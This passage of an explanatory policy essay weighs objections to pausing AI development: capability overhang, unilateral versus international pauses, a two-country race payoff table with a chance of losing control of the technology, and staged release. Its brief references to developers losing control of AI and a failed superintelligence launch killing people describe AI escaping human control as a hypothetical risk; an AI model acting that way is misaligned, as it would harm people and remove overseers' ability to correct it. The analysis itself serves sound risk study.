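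The direction of the result is easier to trust, because it follows mainly from defenders having more steps to complete. But it would not hold for every pair of models. The paper estimates that if both sides use GPT-4o, the defender would take about 35 weeks and the attacker about 39, so the defender would finish first without a head start.

### Does a pause store up progress?

A pause on new AI systems could lead to a sudden leap when it ends, if chips and algorithms keep improving in the meantime. People in the field call this an *overhang*, and Bostrom includes it among more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire. People would also have had no chance to adapt to weaker systems along the way.

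Suppose AI capability doubles every six months and developers release nothing for two years. The next release will be 16 times as capable as the last if development continues at full speed in private, or four times as capable if the pause halves the number of doublings.

Nobody has tried a general pause, so the evidence that progress would build up during one is indirect. Reports that AI companies hold internal models far stronger than their public ones suggest that progress builds up when developers delay release. Mythos Preview found flaws much faster than volunteers could patch them, which showed how a large jump can overwhelm the people who have to respond to it. In the model by Landolt and colleagues, larger jumps call for longer head starts, so a pause that produces a larger jump may require further delay.

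But after the two-year pause, a planner could still release the stored progress in steps, limiting each release to a doubling and observing the results before the next. A sixteenfold increase would then take four steps, as it would have without the pause. Unless the pause speeds up development, the public technology would never be more capable at a given date than it would have been otherwise.

A pause can also make the next step less dangerous if developers use it well. In an example in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a leading developer pauses for 12 months and moves its research computing to safety work. Safety knowledge then grows 2.16 times as fast as usual, so the year produces about as much of it as 26 ordinary months.

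Stored progress is therefore a strong objection to a pause that stops releases, lets everything else continue and then ends without limits. The objection is also hard to answer when several rivals are holding back strong models. Each may fear that another will release first, so a limit on the size of the first step after a pause has to apply to all of them.

### When nobody else waits

A developer that pauses alone has only as much time as its lead over competitors. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new authority and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he puts current leads at a few months, well short of the 12 in the example above. At the rate of learning in that example, a three-month lead would produce about as much safety progress as six and a half ordinary months.

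A government can make a pause last longer, but it may exempt its armed forces, which would move the most dangerous work out of public view. An international ban could cover that work too if inspectors could verify compliance. Bostrom worries that such a ban might become permanent, because development would have stopped everywhere and officials could always find a reason to postpone the restart. A more limited agreement might suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres are idle.

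Many people doubt that rivals would agree to a moratorium. The American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, has pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba's announced plans to invest over $53 billion on the way to superintelligence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could still lead countries to a moratorium.

In a hypothetical race between two countries to build a technology, the winner gains 10 and the loser loses 5. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. Whoever builds the technology may lose control of it, and both countries would then lose 100.

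| What the two countries do | Result for the first country if the chance of losing control is 5% | Result if it is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| Only the first races | 4.5 | −1 |
| Only the second races | −9.75 | −14.5 |
| Both race | −2.6 | −7.75 |

At 5%, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. At 10%, a country that trusts the other to hold back will also hold back, because even winning is no longer worth the risk. The change comes at about 9%. Above that level, each country can hold back out of self-interest, but it needs a reliable way to check what the other is doing, because it will still race if it expects the other to race.

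Uncertainty about the effect size can therefore prevent an agreement. If one country thinks the danger is 5% and the other thinks it is 10%, the first will race and the second will follow. Shared evidence that the danger is high could help an agreement as much as inspections could.

### What each objection counts against

These objections are often used against caution in general, but they count against different things.

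| Objection | Against small steps? | Against long waits? | Only against acting alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People lose benefits | Yes, unless those who gain most go first | Yes | No |
| Attackers find substitutes | No | Yes, once defenders have had time to act | Partly |
| Rivals release anyway | No | Yes, if the wait cannot stop them | Yes |
| Progress builds up | No, it favours them | Yes, if development continues | No, but rivals make it worse |

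Joint action only partly answers the problem of substitutes. It could stop rivals from publishing similar models, but not thieves from stealing one.

Releasing a slightly stronger model to everyone each month does not solve that problem either, because it never gives defenders a lead over attackers. In cybersecurity, the order in which people get access can therefore matter more than the size of each step.

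Releasing a technology in small steps loses less of its benefit if the people who would gain most go first. Suppose a drug would prevent 100 deaths a month if everybody took it, 60 of them among the tenth of people at highest risk. A first stage limited to that tenth would prevent 60 deaths a month, while one limited to a random tenth would prevent only 10. Either stage would expose the same number of people to unknown side effects.

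Terminally ill people can accept the risk of an experimental drug for themselves, but not the risk of launching the superintelligence Bostrom describes, because a failed launch would kill people who had never used it. Launching it in stages would help only if a limited deployment also limited the damage.
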